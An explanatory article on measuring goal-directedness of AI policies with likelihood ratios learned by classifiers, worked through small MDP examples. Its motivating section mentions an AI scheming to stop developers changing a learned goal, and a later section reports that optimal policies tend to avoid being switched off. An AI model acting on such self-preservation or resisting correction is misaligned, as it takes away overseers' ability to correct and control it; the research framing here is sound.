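# Using trained classifiers to estimate likelihood ratios for goal-directedness in AI policies

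## Policies, reward functions and likelihood ratios

In AI safety research, goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of a goal accounts for what a system does. One proposed method estimates how strongly a policy (a rule that says which action a system takes in each state) supports the view that the system has a goal, without requiring a statement of that goal. Researchers generate many policies by optimising randomly chosen goals and many others with no goal at all, then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. They use the classifier's output for a new policy to compute a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that policy is if it was generated with a goal than if it was generated without one.

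Interest in such a number comes partly from concern about unintended goals. An AI system may learn a goal that fits its training but causes unintended behaviour in new situations, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. It might then scheme to keep its developers from changing that goal. Both failures require a system that pursues goals, so Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call goal-directed behaviour a key prerequisite of the danger. They also speculate that a highly capable system that is not goal-directed would avoid these failures entirely. Some interest also comes from governance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that sorts systems into levels of intentionality, which are meant to serve as thresholds for risk management.

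*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds no established method for attributing goals to these agents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

### A world with two rooms

Most of the formal work uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models of an environment made of states, actions and the transitions between states that actions cause. A very small one appears in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a theoretical paper on what goes wrong when a system optimises a stand-in for the true objective. It has two states, here pictured as two rooms, Left and Right. In each room the system can go left or go right, and it always ends up in the room it chose, so going left from Left means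 staying there. It starts in either room with probability one half. (In larger MDPs an action may lead to several possible next states, each with its own probability.)

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies. Two states and two actions give four policies, while ten states and four actions give more than a million.

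A reward function assigns a number to each transition, or in some versions to each state. It is the formal stand-in for a goal. Because the system goes on acting indefinitely, the rewards need weights to keep their sum finite, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, supplies them: a reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma$ near 0 only the next step matters much, and with $\gamma$ near 1 the distant future counts almost in full. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total,

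$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

This example uses the two-room world with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a reward of 3 for moving from Left to Right, 2 for moving back, 1 for staying in Right and 0 for staying in Left. A policy that always changes rooms collects rewards of 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on if it starts in Left, so its discounted return is $3 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 + \dots$, or about 5.33. If it starts in Right, its return is about 4.67. The average over the two starting rooms is 5.

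| Policy | Action in Left | Action in Right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | left | left | 1 |
| Stay | left | right | 1 |
| Always right | right | right | 3 |
| Switch | right | left | 5 |

Switch is therefore the optimal policy for these rewards.

When the candidate goal is known, an evaluator can grade behaviour against the optimum in this way. Arghal and colleagues did so with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, which had to walk to a marked square on grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. The share of its moves that were optimal fell as the grids got larger and had more walls. This drop is hard to attribute to the model's goals, because a system that wants to reach the square but cannot find the way makes the same mistakes as one that does not much care. Another version of the grid included a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the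 moves that were not optimal went towards it. A score against the marked square does not show whether the key was a second goal or just a distraction, and an evaluator cannot compute such a score without a candidate goal.

### Every policy is optimal for something

Testing whether a policy is optimal for some reward function, rather than for a named goal, can't distinguish policies that have goals from those that don't, because every policy is optimal for at least one reward function. If the reward is the same for every transition, all policies earn the same total, so all of them are optimal.

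Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell encountered this problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which introduced the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits them with first noticing that even a reward of zero everywhere explains any observed behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still calls the task ill-posed for the same reason.

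Ruling out constant rewards does not help. The proof in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives a reward of 0 to every action the policy takes and −1 to every action it never takes, so no policy can do better. If the policy is deterministic, it is also the only optimal one, because any other policy receives a reward of −1 somewhere. For Stay in the two-room world, the rewards are 0 for staying put and −1 for changing rooms. Stay is then the only policy that optimally pursues this goal, even though it never does anything.

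The same construction makes a randomising policy optimal, but never uniquely optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If that mixture is optimal, then each of the three moves must be equally good, so a player who always chooses rock does just as well. This holds for Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

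A similar point holds in expected utility theory, where a utility function over outcomes or whole histories takes the place of the reward function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, whose behaviour also maximises expected utility for some utility function.

Could more data narrow things down? Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a fairly complete answer. They start from a theorem of Ng and Russell: the reward functions that make a given policy optimal are exactly those that satisfy a certain set of linear inequalities. For Stay in the two-room world the inequalities are short enough to write out. Let $r_{LR}$ be the reward for moving from Left to Right, and so on for the other transitions. With $\gamma = 0.5$, staying in Left forever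 is worth $2r_{LL}$, while crossing once and then staying in Right is worth $r_{LR} + r_{RR}$. Stay is optimal exactly when

$$2r_{LL} \ge r_{LR} + r_{RR} \quad\text{and}\quad 2r_{RR} \ge r_{RL} + r_{LL}.$$

Infinitely many reward functions satisfy both conditions. Some differ only in their units, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all of them by a positive number never changes what is optimal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states, for example, describe the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Others represent different goals for which the same actions are optimal in this environment. Amin and Singh show that an observer can distinguish these goals by watching the agent in other environments. They also show that if the observer can choose the transitions, the number of environments needed is small and grows only logarithmically.

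Two things limit how useful this result is for measuring goal-directedness. First, no experiment can rule out a constant reward function, because an agent that is indifferent to everything could behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a goal. Second, the method assumes that the agent behaves optimally for some reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore identify which goal an agent has, if it has one, but not whether it has one. Optimality for some reward function cannot be the test of that, because every policy would pass.

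Policies do differ in how probable they are. A system that optimises a goal may be much more likely to produce a given policy than a system that does not, or much less likely, and we can compare these probabilities without identifying the goal.

### Likelihood ratios and odds

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose one hypothesis about the two-room system is that it optimises a reward of 1 for every arrival in Right and 0 for every arrival in Left. Always right is the only optimal policy for that reward, so the hypothesis gives it probability 1. The rival hypothesis is that a separate fair coin toss fixed the action in each room, which gives each of the four policies probability 1/4. If the observed policy is Always right, the ratio is $1 / 0.25 = 4$ in favour of the goal. A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence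 either way. If the system had followed Stay instead, the ratio would be 0, even though Stay is uniquely optimal for a different reward, because the ratio depends on which two hypotheses are compared.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the size of the world. If a world has ten states with two actions each, and a goal fixes the right action in every state, a policy that matches the goal perfectly gets a ratio of $2^{10} = 1024$, because ten coin tosses would pick all the right actions with a probability of only 1/1024.

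To turn the ratio into a belief one needs odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before the observation and posterior odds the odds after it. When the two hypotheses are the only ones in play, Bayes' rule connects them by a single multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}.$$

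Suppose that in a large collection of two-room policies, one in ten came from optimising the reward for Right and the rest came from coin tosses. The prior odds that a policy drawn from the collection was optimised are 1 to 9. Seeing that the policy is Always right multiplies these odds by 4, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13, about 31%. The observation roughly triples the probability of a goal, but coin tosses are still the more likely explanation.

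The same policy would have a different posterior probability if it came from a different collection. If half the policies in the collection came from optimisation, the posterior probability is 80%. If one in a hundred did, it is a little under 4%. The ratio is 4 in all three cases, because it measures only the evidence from the policy's behaviour. A posterior probability also depends on the base rate, the proportion of goal-pursuing policies in the population from which this one came, and examining a single policy can't reveal that. For trained AI systems nobody knows the base rate, and it is not even clear which population to count. This is a good reason to publish the ratio by itself and let readers supply their own prior odds. Doing so also invites error, since anyone who hears "a ratio of 4" and thinks "80% likely" has assumed even prior odds without noticing.

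So far the hypothesis has been that the system seeks one particular goal. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which the likelihood under each hypothesis is a weighted average over many specific possibilities. If the hypothesis is that the system seeks either Left or Right, with weight 1/2 on each, then Always right has probability 1/2 under it and the ratio drops from 4 to 2.

A measure of goal-directedness has to take this averaged form because the goal is unknown, and the measure that Xu and Rivera propose averages over randomly drawn reward functions. The average is easy to work out on paper for two rooms and two candidate goals, but there is no practical way to compute it exactly over every possible reward function in a larger world. Direct estimates are also difficult because, as Xu and Rivera point out, a tiny change in the rewards can change which policy is optimal.

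### Simulators and classifiers

Sampling policies is much easier than computing their probabilities. A short program can pick rewards at random, solve the MDP for an optimal policy, record the policy and repeat this ten thousand times, but it cannot compute the probability that it would produce a given policy. Statisticians call such a program a simulator, and statistical inference that relies on one is called simulation-based inference.

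Particle physics has the best-known case. At a collider such as the Large Hadron Collider, physicists smash protons together and record the signals that the debris leaves in a detector. Their simulator draws the outcome of a collision from the theory under study, lets unstable particles decay and others break up into sprays of further particles, tracks all of these through the material of the detector and produces the electronic signals. Each step is a random draw that is easy to make. But a vast number of different intermediate histories could have led to the same signals, and the probability of those signals is the sum over all of them, which no computer can carry out. Physicists can still run the simulator many times with a hypothetical new particle in the theory and many times without it. This gives them two large sets of simulated collisions, but no formula for the probability of the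 signals under either version of the theory.

The policy problem has the same structure, with the reward function in place of the hidden history. Many different reward functions lead to the same policy, so the policy's probability is a sum over all of them.

A classifier is a function that takes a description of an object and assigns the object to a class. The description consists of features, which for a policy might include the number of states in which it stays put. When there are two classes, a probabilistic classifier returns an estimate of the probability that the object belongs to the first. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a number $z$, and returns $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is always between 0 and 1. A neural network applies several layers of similar calculations and can represent far more complicated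 functions.

The weights come from training on examples with known labels. For each example, the training program computes a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. A classifier that gave the correct label 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 incurs about 2.3, so confident mistakes add much more to the average. Scores too close to 0.5 also raise it. Suppose that out of every 100 training policies with a certain description, 75 came from optimising a reward and 25 from coin tosses. The score with the lowest average loss for that description is 0.75. A classifier that gets close to this score has learned from examples how often each process produces such policies relative to the other. That is enough to compute a likelihood ratio without calculating the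 probability of the description under either process.

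## Goal-directedness as a ratio between two ways of generating policies

Training a classifier of this kind takes two sets of policies, so researchers have to choose two ways of generating them. Xu and Rivera build that choice into their definition. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ is

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{goal process})}{P(\pi \mid \text{baseline process})}.$$

The goal process, in the numerator, draws a reward function and optimises it. The baseline process, in the denominator, might choose every action at random. $G$ is a Bayes factor because the reward function is random. A policy can have a high $G$ even if neither process produced it.

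### Three ways to generate a policy

Xu and Rivera start from an MDP that has states, actions and transitions but no rewards of its own, and they use three procedures.

Uniform policy sampling (UPS) draws a policy uniformly from all possible policies. For deterministic policies, this means picking a random action in each state, so every policy has probability $1/|A|^{|S|}$.

Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a reward for every transition, or for every state, independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. It then solves the MDP for those rewards and returns an optimal or nearly optimal policy.

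Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) adds a step at the start. It draws a number $k$ between 1 and the total number of transitions, then picks $k$ transitions at random and gives each a random reward. All other rewards are zero or close to it. In larger environments, Xu and Rivera fix the share of rewarded states at 1% instead of drawing it at random.

UPS is the same procedure with all rewards set to zero. Every policy is then optimal, so choosing randomly among the optimal policies is the same as choosing randomly among all policies.

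Real systems are almost never exactly optimal, so Xu and Rivera let the goal process return somewhat suboptimal policies. It first draws a tolerance $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. It can then look for a policy whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best, for instance by stopping training early, or it can use an $\epsilon$-greedy policy, which takes the best action except for an occasional random one. A learner that stops early tends to make mistakes in states it has rarely visited, whereas an $\epsilon$-greedy policy is equally likely to make them in any state.

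The ratio measures different things depending on which procedures are compared. URS over UPS measures optimality and generality, or how much a policy looks like the product of optimising some reward function, no matter which. USS over URS measures sparsity. Both of these procedures optimise a reward function, and a high ratio means that the policy looks more like the result of a few important rewards than of many small ones. Xu and Rivera care about sparsity for two reasons. A sparse reward function is simpler to specify, which makes it less likely to be a contrived explanation of the behaviour. Optimising one should also require more foresight, since most steps towards a distant reward earn no reward themselves.

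The ratios multiply:

$$\frac{P(\pi \mid \text{USS})}{P(\pi \mid \text{UPS})} = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{USS})}{P(\pi \mid \text{URS})} \times \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi \mid \text{UPS})}.$$

Xu and Rivera suggest using such a chain when USS and UPS policies differ so much that comparing them directly would give only extreme values.

### Exact ratios for two rooms

The two-room world is small enough to work out $G$ exactly. We describe each action as staying or moving, so the policy Always left stays in Left and moves from Right. URS draws the four transition rewards $r_{LL}$, $r_{LR}$, $r_{RL}$ and $r_{RR}$ independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is close to 1.

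With such a discount factor, rewards collected only once hardly matter. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) shows that only the average reward per step counts in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. The paper also considers the probability that an action or a course of behaviour is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. This probability is the forerunner of $P(\pi \mid \text{URS})$.

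In two rooms, every policy ends up in one of three cycles:

- staying in Left, with an average reward of $r_{LL}$
- staying in Right, with an average reward of $r_{RR}$
- going back and forth, with an average reward of $(r_{LR} + r_{RL})/2$

An optimal policy goes to the best cycle and remains there. If staying in Left is best, the optimal policy is Always left, because a system that starts in Right should move once and then remain in Left. If going back and forth is best, the optimal policy is Switch. Stay keeps the system in whichever room it started in, so it can be optimal only if $r_{LL}$ and $r_{RR}$ are exactly equal, which has probability zero.

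What remains is the probability that each cycle is the best. Rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1, and call the rescaled average of the two crossing rewards $u$. Each of the two staying rewards is below $u$ with probability $u$, so both are below it with probability $u^2$. The expected value of $u^2$ is the squared mean of $u$ plus its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[u^2] = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{24} = \frac{7}{24} = \frac{14}{48}.$$

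This is the probability of Switch. The other 34/48 is split equally between Always left and Always right, because the two rooms are interchangeable.

| Policy | In Left | In Right | URS | UPS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | stay | move | 17/48 | 12/48 | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 |
| Always right | move | stay | 17/48 | 12/48 | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 |
| Switch | move | move | 14/48 | 12/48 | 14/12 ≈ 1.17 |
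| Stay | stay | stay | 0 | 12/48 | 0 |

Switch comes up less often than the two policies that settle in one room because an average of two random rewards is less likely to be extreme than a single reward.

Most of these ratios are small. When the only candidate goal was to reach Right, Always right had a ratio of 4. Averaging over all reward functions lowers it to 1.42, which would raise a 50% prior probability of goal-directedness to about 59%. The ratio of 0 for Stay would rule out the goal process, but only if that process always produces perfectly optimal policies. If it generated one in ten of its policies by coin tosses, the ratio for Stay would be 0.1, and the others would fall to 1.375 and 1.15.

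With UPS as the baseline, $G$ cannot exceed the number of policies, although Xu and Rivera give its range as zero to infinity. Every policy has the same probability under UPS, so $G(\pi)$ equals $P(\pi \mid \text{URS})$ times the number of policies, and a probability cannot be greater than 1. The maximum is 4 in the two-room world and 1,048,576 in a world with ten states and four actions. A policy reaches this maximum only if URS always produces that policy. Because the probabilities under URS sum to 1, the unweighted average of $G$ over all policies is 1, so some policies can score above 1 only if others score below it.

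The ratio of USS to URS has no such ceiling. In the sparsest case, only one of the four transitions has a nonzero reward, and a coin toss settles ties. If the reward is positive, the best policy collects it as often as possible. If it is negative, any policy that avoids that transition is optimal, so a penalty on moving from Left to Right makes both Always left and Stay optimal. Over all cases under USS, Switch has probability 3/8, Always left and Always right have 1/4 each, and Stay has 1/8. The ratio is then 9/7 for Switch and 12/17 for Always left and Always right. URS never produces Stay, but USS sometimes does because staying put avoids a penalty on moving, so Stay gets an infinite score for sparsity.

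### Explicit likelihoods for agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already computed a ratio of this kind without a classifier. They start from two of the ways the philosopher Daniel Dennett says people explain behaviour: the physical stance, which means predicting what a system will do from its mechanism, and the intentional stance, which means predicting it from beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola. For the network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

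Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into two weighted averages, which they call mixtures. A device is a rule $d$ that gives probabilities for the next action directly from the past inputs and outputs. An agent is a policy $\pi_u$ that approximately maximises some utility function $u$. For a sequence of actions $y$ and a sequence of observations $x$, the two mixtures are

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x),$$

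where the weights $w$ add up to 1 in each. Both mixtures get a prior probability of 1/2, so the probability that the system is an agent is $M_g/(M_g + M_d)$. The corresponding odds are $M_g/M_d$, which is a goal process over a baseline process.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small gridworld with walls and four coloured balloons. They steered a triangle by hand along various paths and calculated the two likelihoods for each path.

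For the agent mixture, they used four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. They solved the MDP for each goal and noted which moves along the path were optimal for it. An agent makes an optimal move with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move with probability $\epsilon$, and the calculation averages over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. For a ten-move path where only one of the four directions is optimal at each step, the likelihood under a goal is 1/11 if every move is optimal for that goal and 1/330 if one move is wrong. A system that moves at random would produce any particular ten-move path with a probability of about one in a million, so a purposeful path can be much more likely under the agent mixture than under random movement, even if it includes a mistake.

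The devices respond only to the type of cell in front of them and their last move. There are 24 such combinations and $4^{24}$ deterministic rules. Orseau and colleagues again allow for errors and average over all the possibilities. The first action in a new combination has probability 1/4. If the device repeats that action the next two times the combination comes up, the repeats have probabilities 2/5 and 1/2, so regular reactions soon become easy to predict.

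The results for six paths are below, as the natural logarithm of the ratio of agent to device. Positive numbers favour the agent, and each increase of 2.3 multiplies the ratio by about ten.

| Path | Log ratio | Better description |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | −19.4 | device |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | −17.2 | device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 6.9 | agent |
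| Taking a slow route to the blue balloon | 11.5 | agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 34.2 | agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | −2.5 | device |

The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It still gives stronger evidence of an agent than the direct path to the magenta balloon, with a ratio of roughly 98,000 to 1 compared with 940 to 1. Longer paths offer more opportunities to tell the two descriptions apart, so the size of the ratio partly reflects the amount of data.

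The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device. But a model that gives each direction a probability of 1/4 at every step would predict this path better than either mixture does. The 92% means only that the device mixture predicts the path better than the other mixture. We can't tell from the ratio alone that both predict it poorly.

For the path with a change of direction, Orseau and colleagues used a mixture of agents whose goals can change along the way. With agents that keep one goal throughout, the log ratio is about −27.7, which strongly favors the device. Both calculations use the same path and the same four balloons, so the result depends on whether the goal process lets agents change goals.

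### From explicit sums to samples

The two methods correspond closely, term by term.

| | Orseau and colleagues | Xu and Rivera |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a sequence of actions | a whole policy |
| Goals | a weighted list of utility functions | random reward functions |
| Mistakes | an average over all $\epsilon$ | a random $\epsilon$ for each policy |
| Baseline | a weighted list of input-output rules | all policies equally likely |
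| Prior | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Calculation | explicit sums | samples and a classifier |

The baselines differ most. UPS does not favour simple rules, whereas the device mixture gives regular reactions a high likelihood. The policy of always going left follows from a one-line rule, so a baseline that favours simple rules would produce it more than a quarter of the time, which would lower its ratio. Xu and Rivera find the device mixture more elegant and regard UPS as a rough approximation of it.

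The main advantage of sampling is that it takes less computation than calculating the mixtures exactly. Calculating the agent mixture requires solving the MDP separately for every goal. Four balloons require only four solutions, but if any combination of 100 cells could be rewarding, there would be more than $10^{30}$ goals. If rewards can take any value between −1 and 1, the sum over goals becomes an integral with one dimension per reward. The device mixture is practical to calculate only because the rules are simple enough for a closed formula. In the most general version that Orseau and colleagues describe, the mixtures include every computable rule and utility function, with more weight on those that have shorter descriptions, and no computer can evaluate these mixtures exactly.

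In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) avoid the sum by searching for the single utility function that best predicts the behaviour, but they warn that even this search may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. With a classifier, the number of MDPs to solve depends only on the number of training examples.

Several objections to the agent and device mixtures also apply to $G$, since sampling does not remove the conceptual problems. The devices in the gridworld are simple behavioural rules rather than simulations of physics, so they are closer to what Dennett calls the design stance, which predicts behaviour from what a system is designed to do. Orseau and colleagues explicitly leave this stance out. This affects how to describe the result more than the result itself.

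A more serious objection is that the method can fit spurious goals to any behaviour. Orseau and colleagues picked the four balloons by hand, but the general method would also include utility functions that reward exactly the path the system took. One version of the method handicaps the agents by squaring the prior weight of each utility function, so that complicated goals count for much less. The size of this penalty is rather arbitrary. It also affects complicated goals that a system really has, and so could favour the device for the wrong reason. USS makes a similar choice when it treats sparse rewards as simple.

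Trivial goals are less of a problem than they might seem. Every action is optimal for a constant reward, but the likelihood is divided equally among the optimal actions. Each of four moves therefore gets a probability of 1/4, so a constant reward predicts no better than chance.

The treatment of mistakes is harder to defend. An average chess player who faces a grandmaster is clearly trying to win, but makes many bad moves because of plans that overlook something or false beliefs about the position. Since these mistakes aren't random, an $\epsilon$-greedy model explains such a player badly, and so does a goal process that adds random errors to optimal policies. If few policies in the numerator fail the way real systems do, a low ratio may reflect limited skill instead of the absence of a goal.

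### Policies that minimise a reward

A policy that does as badly as possible on some reward function is optimal for the negative of that function. URS draws a reward function and its negative with equal probability, so it does not distinguish the best policy for a function from the worst. In the two-room world, with a reward for every arrival in Right, Always right is the best policy and Always left is the worst. Both have a ratio of 17/12.

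The measure of MacDermott and colleagues has the same property even when the reward function is known. They argue that this makes sense if the aim is to measure how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, since consistently terrible results are no more accidental than consistently excellent ones. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest giving a policy a negative score if it does worse than random. That isn't possible for $G$, because it doesn't specify a reward function by which to judge whether a policy does worse than random.

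### Short-sighted policies

A myopic system, which considers only the immediate reward, may be much less dangerous than one with long-term plans, so a useful measure should not give it a high score. Xu and Rivera offer what they call a loose argument that the measure will not. If a policy takes an action in some state because the immediate reward there is very high, many other policies take the same action in that state and do just as well there. The policy is only one of many, so its probability under URS is low.

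This argument is only about the numerator. The denominator is also small, because many policies share the same action under UPS too, so we can't infer anything about the ratio from this argument. If every policy sampled by URS took that action in that state, with actions in all other states chosen at random, all the policies with that action would score above 1.

An exact calculation shows that the two processes become easier to tell apart as the optimiser looks further ahead. With a discount factor of 0, the best action in each of the two rooms depends only on which of two independent rewards is higher. All four policies then have probability 1/4 under URS and a ratio of exactly 1, so the ratio cannot detect short-sighted optimisation here. With a discount factor of 0.5, Stay has probability 5/36 and a ratio of 0.56, while the other three policies each have probability 31/108 and a ratio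 of 1.15.

But $G$ evaluates the policy, not the planning behind it. If a myopic system happens to end up with Always right, an evaluator who uses a discount factor close to 1 will give it 17/12, as if it had looked far ahead. The ratio of 1 also depends on having a separate reward for each transition. If the rewards belong to the rooms, both myopic and far-sighted systems go to the better room and stay there. Always left and Always right then have a ratio of 2 at any discount factor, and Switch and Stay have a ratio of 0. When every destination is one step away, an evaluator can't tell from the policy how far ahead the system was looking.

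The result for Switch is related to Wentworth's (2024) observation in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* that goals about a distant final outcome, unlike short-term goals, restrict which behaviour can be optimal. If a system cares only about where it ends up, always moving from Left to Right and from Right to Left would require it to value Right above Left and Left above Right, which is impossible. Turner and colleagues also show that alternating between two states is never strictly better than staying in one of them when rewards depend only on the state. Switch scores above 1 in the first calculation because URS could reward crossing itself. Whoever chooses the goal process has to decide whether crossing should count as a goal.

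### Policies that are optimal for many rewards

Xu and Rivera take optimality for a wide range of reward functions as a sign that a policy is goal-directed. A policy's probability under URS rises with the number of reward functions for which it is optimal, and falls when many other policies are also optimal for those functions.

MacDermott and colleagues observed an effect like the second in a gridworld with a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policies for each version. The scores fell as the goal became easier to reach, because reaching it provided less evidence of deliberate optimisation. When they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the scores stayed high. The policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares fit them well. Such a narrow fit raises $G$ less, because $G$ weights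 each reward function by how often the goal process draws it.

Being optimal for many rewards can also have little to do with a system's actual goal. Suppose a corridor forks. One branch ends in a single room, and the other leads to a junction with three more rooms. The system can't leave a room once it enters. Each room has an independent random reward, and the discount factor is close to 1. A policy consists of a choice at the fork and a choice at the junction, so there are six policies, each with probability 1/6 under UPS.

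The single room is the best of the four with probability 1/4. The three policies that go there differ only in what they would do at the junction, so each has probability 1/12 under URS and a ratio of 1/2. Each of the three policies that go the other way has probability 1/4 and a ratio of 3/2. Under $G$, the behaviour of a system built solely to reach the single room is therefore evidence against a goal, even if the system does so perfectly.

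Turner and colleagues prove that this pattern extends beyond the corridor example. In environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions keep options open. Being switched off leaves no further options, much like entering the single room, so they conclude that optimal policies will tend to avoid it. A system that keeps its options open would therefore tend to get a high ratio whatever its goal, while a system whose goal is to shut itself down would tend to get a low one.

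## How a classifier's output becomes a likelihood ratio

A short calculation connects a classifier's score, which lies between 0 and 1, to $G$, which can be far above 1. Let $p_1(\pi)$ be the probability that the goal process produces the policy $\pi$, and $p_0(\pi)$ the probability that the baseline process does. The score $s(\pi)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that $\pi$ came from the goal process. Half of the training policies come from each process.

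### The score with the lowest expected loss

The usual name for the negative-logarithm loss is cross-entropy. Averaged over everything that the two processes could produce, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\pi}\Big[p_1(\pi)\log s(\pi) + p_0(\pi)\log\big(1-s(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

If the classifier can give any score to any policy, we can minimise each term of the sum on its own. Setting the derivative with respect to $s(\pi)$ to zero gives

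$$\frac{p_1(\pi)}{s(\pi)} = \frac{p_0(\pi)}{1-s(\pi)}, \quad\text{so}\quad s^*(\pi) = \frac{p_1(\pi)}{p_1(\pi)+p_0(\pi)}.$$

The loss rises on both sides of this point, so it is a minimum. Dividing $s^*$ by $1-s^*$ removes the shared denominator:

$$\frac{s^*(\pi)}{1-s^*(\pi)} = \frac{p_1(\pi)}{p_0(\pi)} = G(\pi).$$

Xu and Rivera get the same formula from Bayes' rule. They imagine a coin toss that decides which process generates the policy. The prior odds are then even, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio.

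In the two-room world, 48 policies drawn from URS would include 17 copies of Always left on average, and 48 drawn from UPS would include 12. The best score for Always left is therefore 17/29, or about 0.59. Dividing that by one minus the score, 12/29, gives 17/12, the ratio worked out earlier. Switch gets a score of 14/26, which gives a ratio of 14/12, and Stay gets a score of 0.

This classifier is the best possible, but it would identify the right process for only 62.5% of policies. Its average loss is 0.60, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that always outputs 0.5. The two processes mostly produce the same policies, so low accuracy here doesn't indicate that the ratio is wrong.

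When a classifier computes its score $s$ as $1/(1+e^{-z})$, as logistic regression and most neural networks do, $s/(1-s)$ equals $e^z$, so $z$ is the logarithm of the learned ratio. Hermans, Begy and Louppe (2019), in *Likelihood-free MCMC with Amortized Approximate Ratio Estimators*, recommend using $z$ directly, because rounding destroys information in scores very close to 0 or 1. In single-precision arithmetic, a score of 0.99999999 rounds to exactly 1, so the computed ratio is infinite instead of about 100 million.

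Squared error also works as a loss because it has the same minimiser as cross-entropy, and some other losses are minimised by the ratio itself. Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman (2023), in *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers*, compared four losses on two normal distributions with a known ratio. With standard network outputs, cross-entropy and squared error had an average error of about 0.008, while the two losses that target the ratio directly had errors of 0.015 and 0.025. Most of that gap disappeared when the network output the logarithm of the ratio. Counting wrong answers does not work as a loss. In the two-room world, the best strategy under that loss is to answer "URS" for every policy except Stay, which does not distinguish 17/12 from 14/12.

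### What the derivation assumes

The sum in $L$ runs over all possible policies, weighted by their true probabilities, but training minimises the average loss over a finite sample. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, call these two quantities the risk and the empirical risk. With 100 policies from each process, the expected counts for Always left are about 35 and 25, but counts of 30 and 29, or 40 and 21, would not be unusual, and they would give ratios of 1.03 and 1.9 instead of 1.42. In larger worlds, most policies may appear only once in the training set. A flexible classifier can then reach a training loss of zero by outputting 1 for every policy from the goal process and 0 for every other, which makes all its learned ratios infinite or zero.

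The classifier must also be able to represent $s^*$. Suppose that we train a logistic regression on two features, whether the policy stays in Left and whether it stays in Right, with a constant added to the weighted sum. Even with unlimited data, it gets every ratio wrong:

| Policy | True ratio | Learned ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Always left, Always right | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| Switch | 1.17 | 2.01 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.39 |

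Staying in one room raises the true ratio, but staying in both makes it zero. A weighted sum can't represent this, because each feature moves $z$ in the same direction whatever the value of the other. With the lowest-loss weights, every stay counts as evidence against a goal, so the estimated ratio for Always left is below 1 when the true ratio is above 1.

The formula also needs the proportions of the two classes. If a share $q$ of the training policies comes from the goal process, the minimiser satisfies

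$$\frac{s^*(\pi)}{1-s^*(\pi)} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{p_1(\pi)}{p_0(\pi)}.$$

When three quarters of the policies come from URS, the score for Always left rises to 0.81, and $s/(1-s)$ gives 4.25, three times the correct ratio. Dividing by 3 corrects this, but finding that factor requires knowing what proportion of the policies came from URS.

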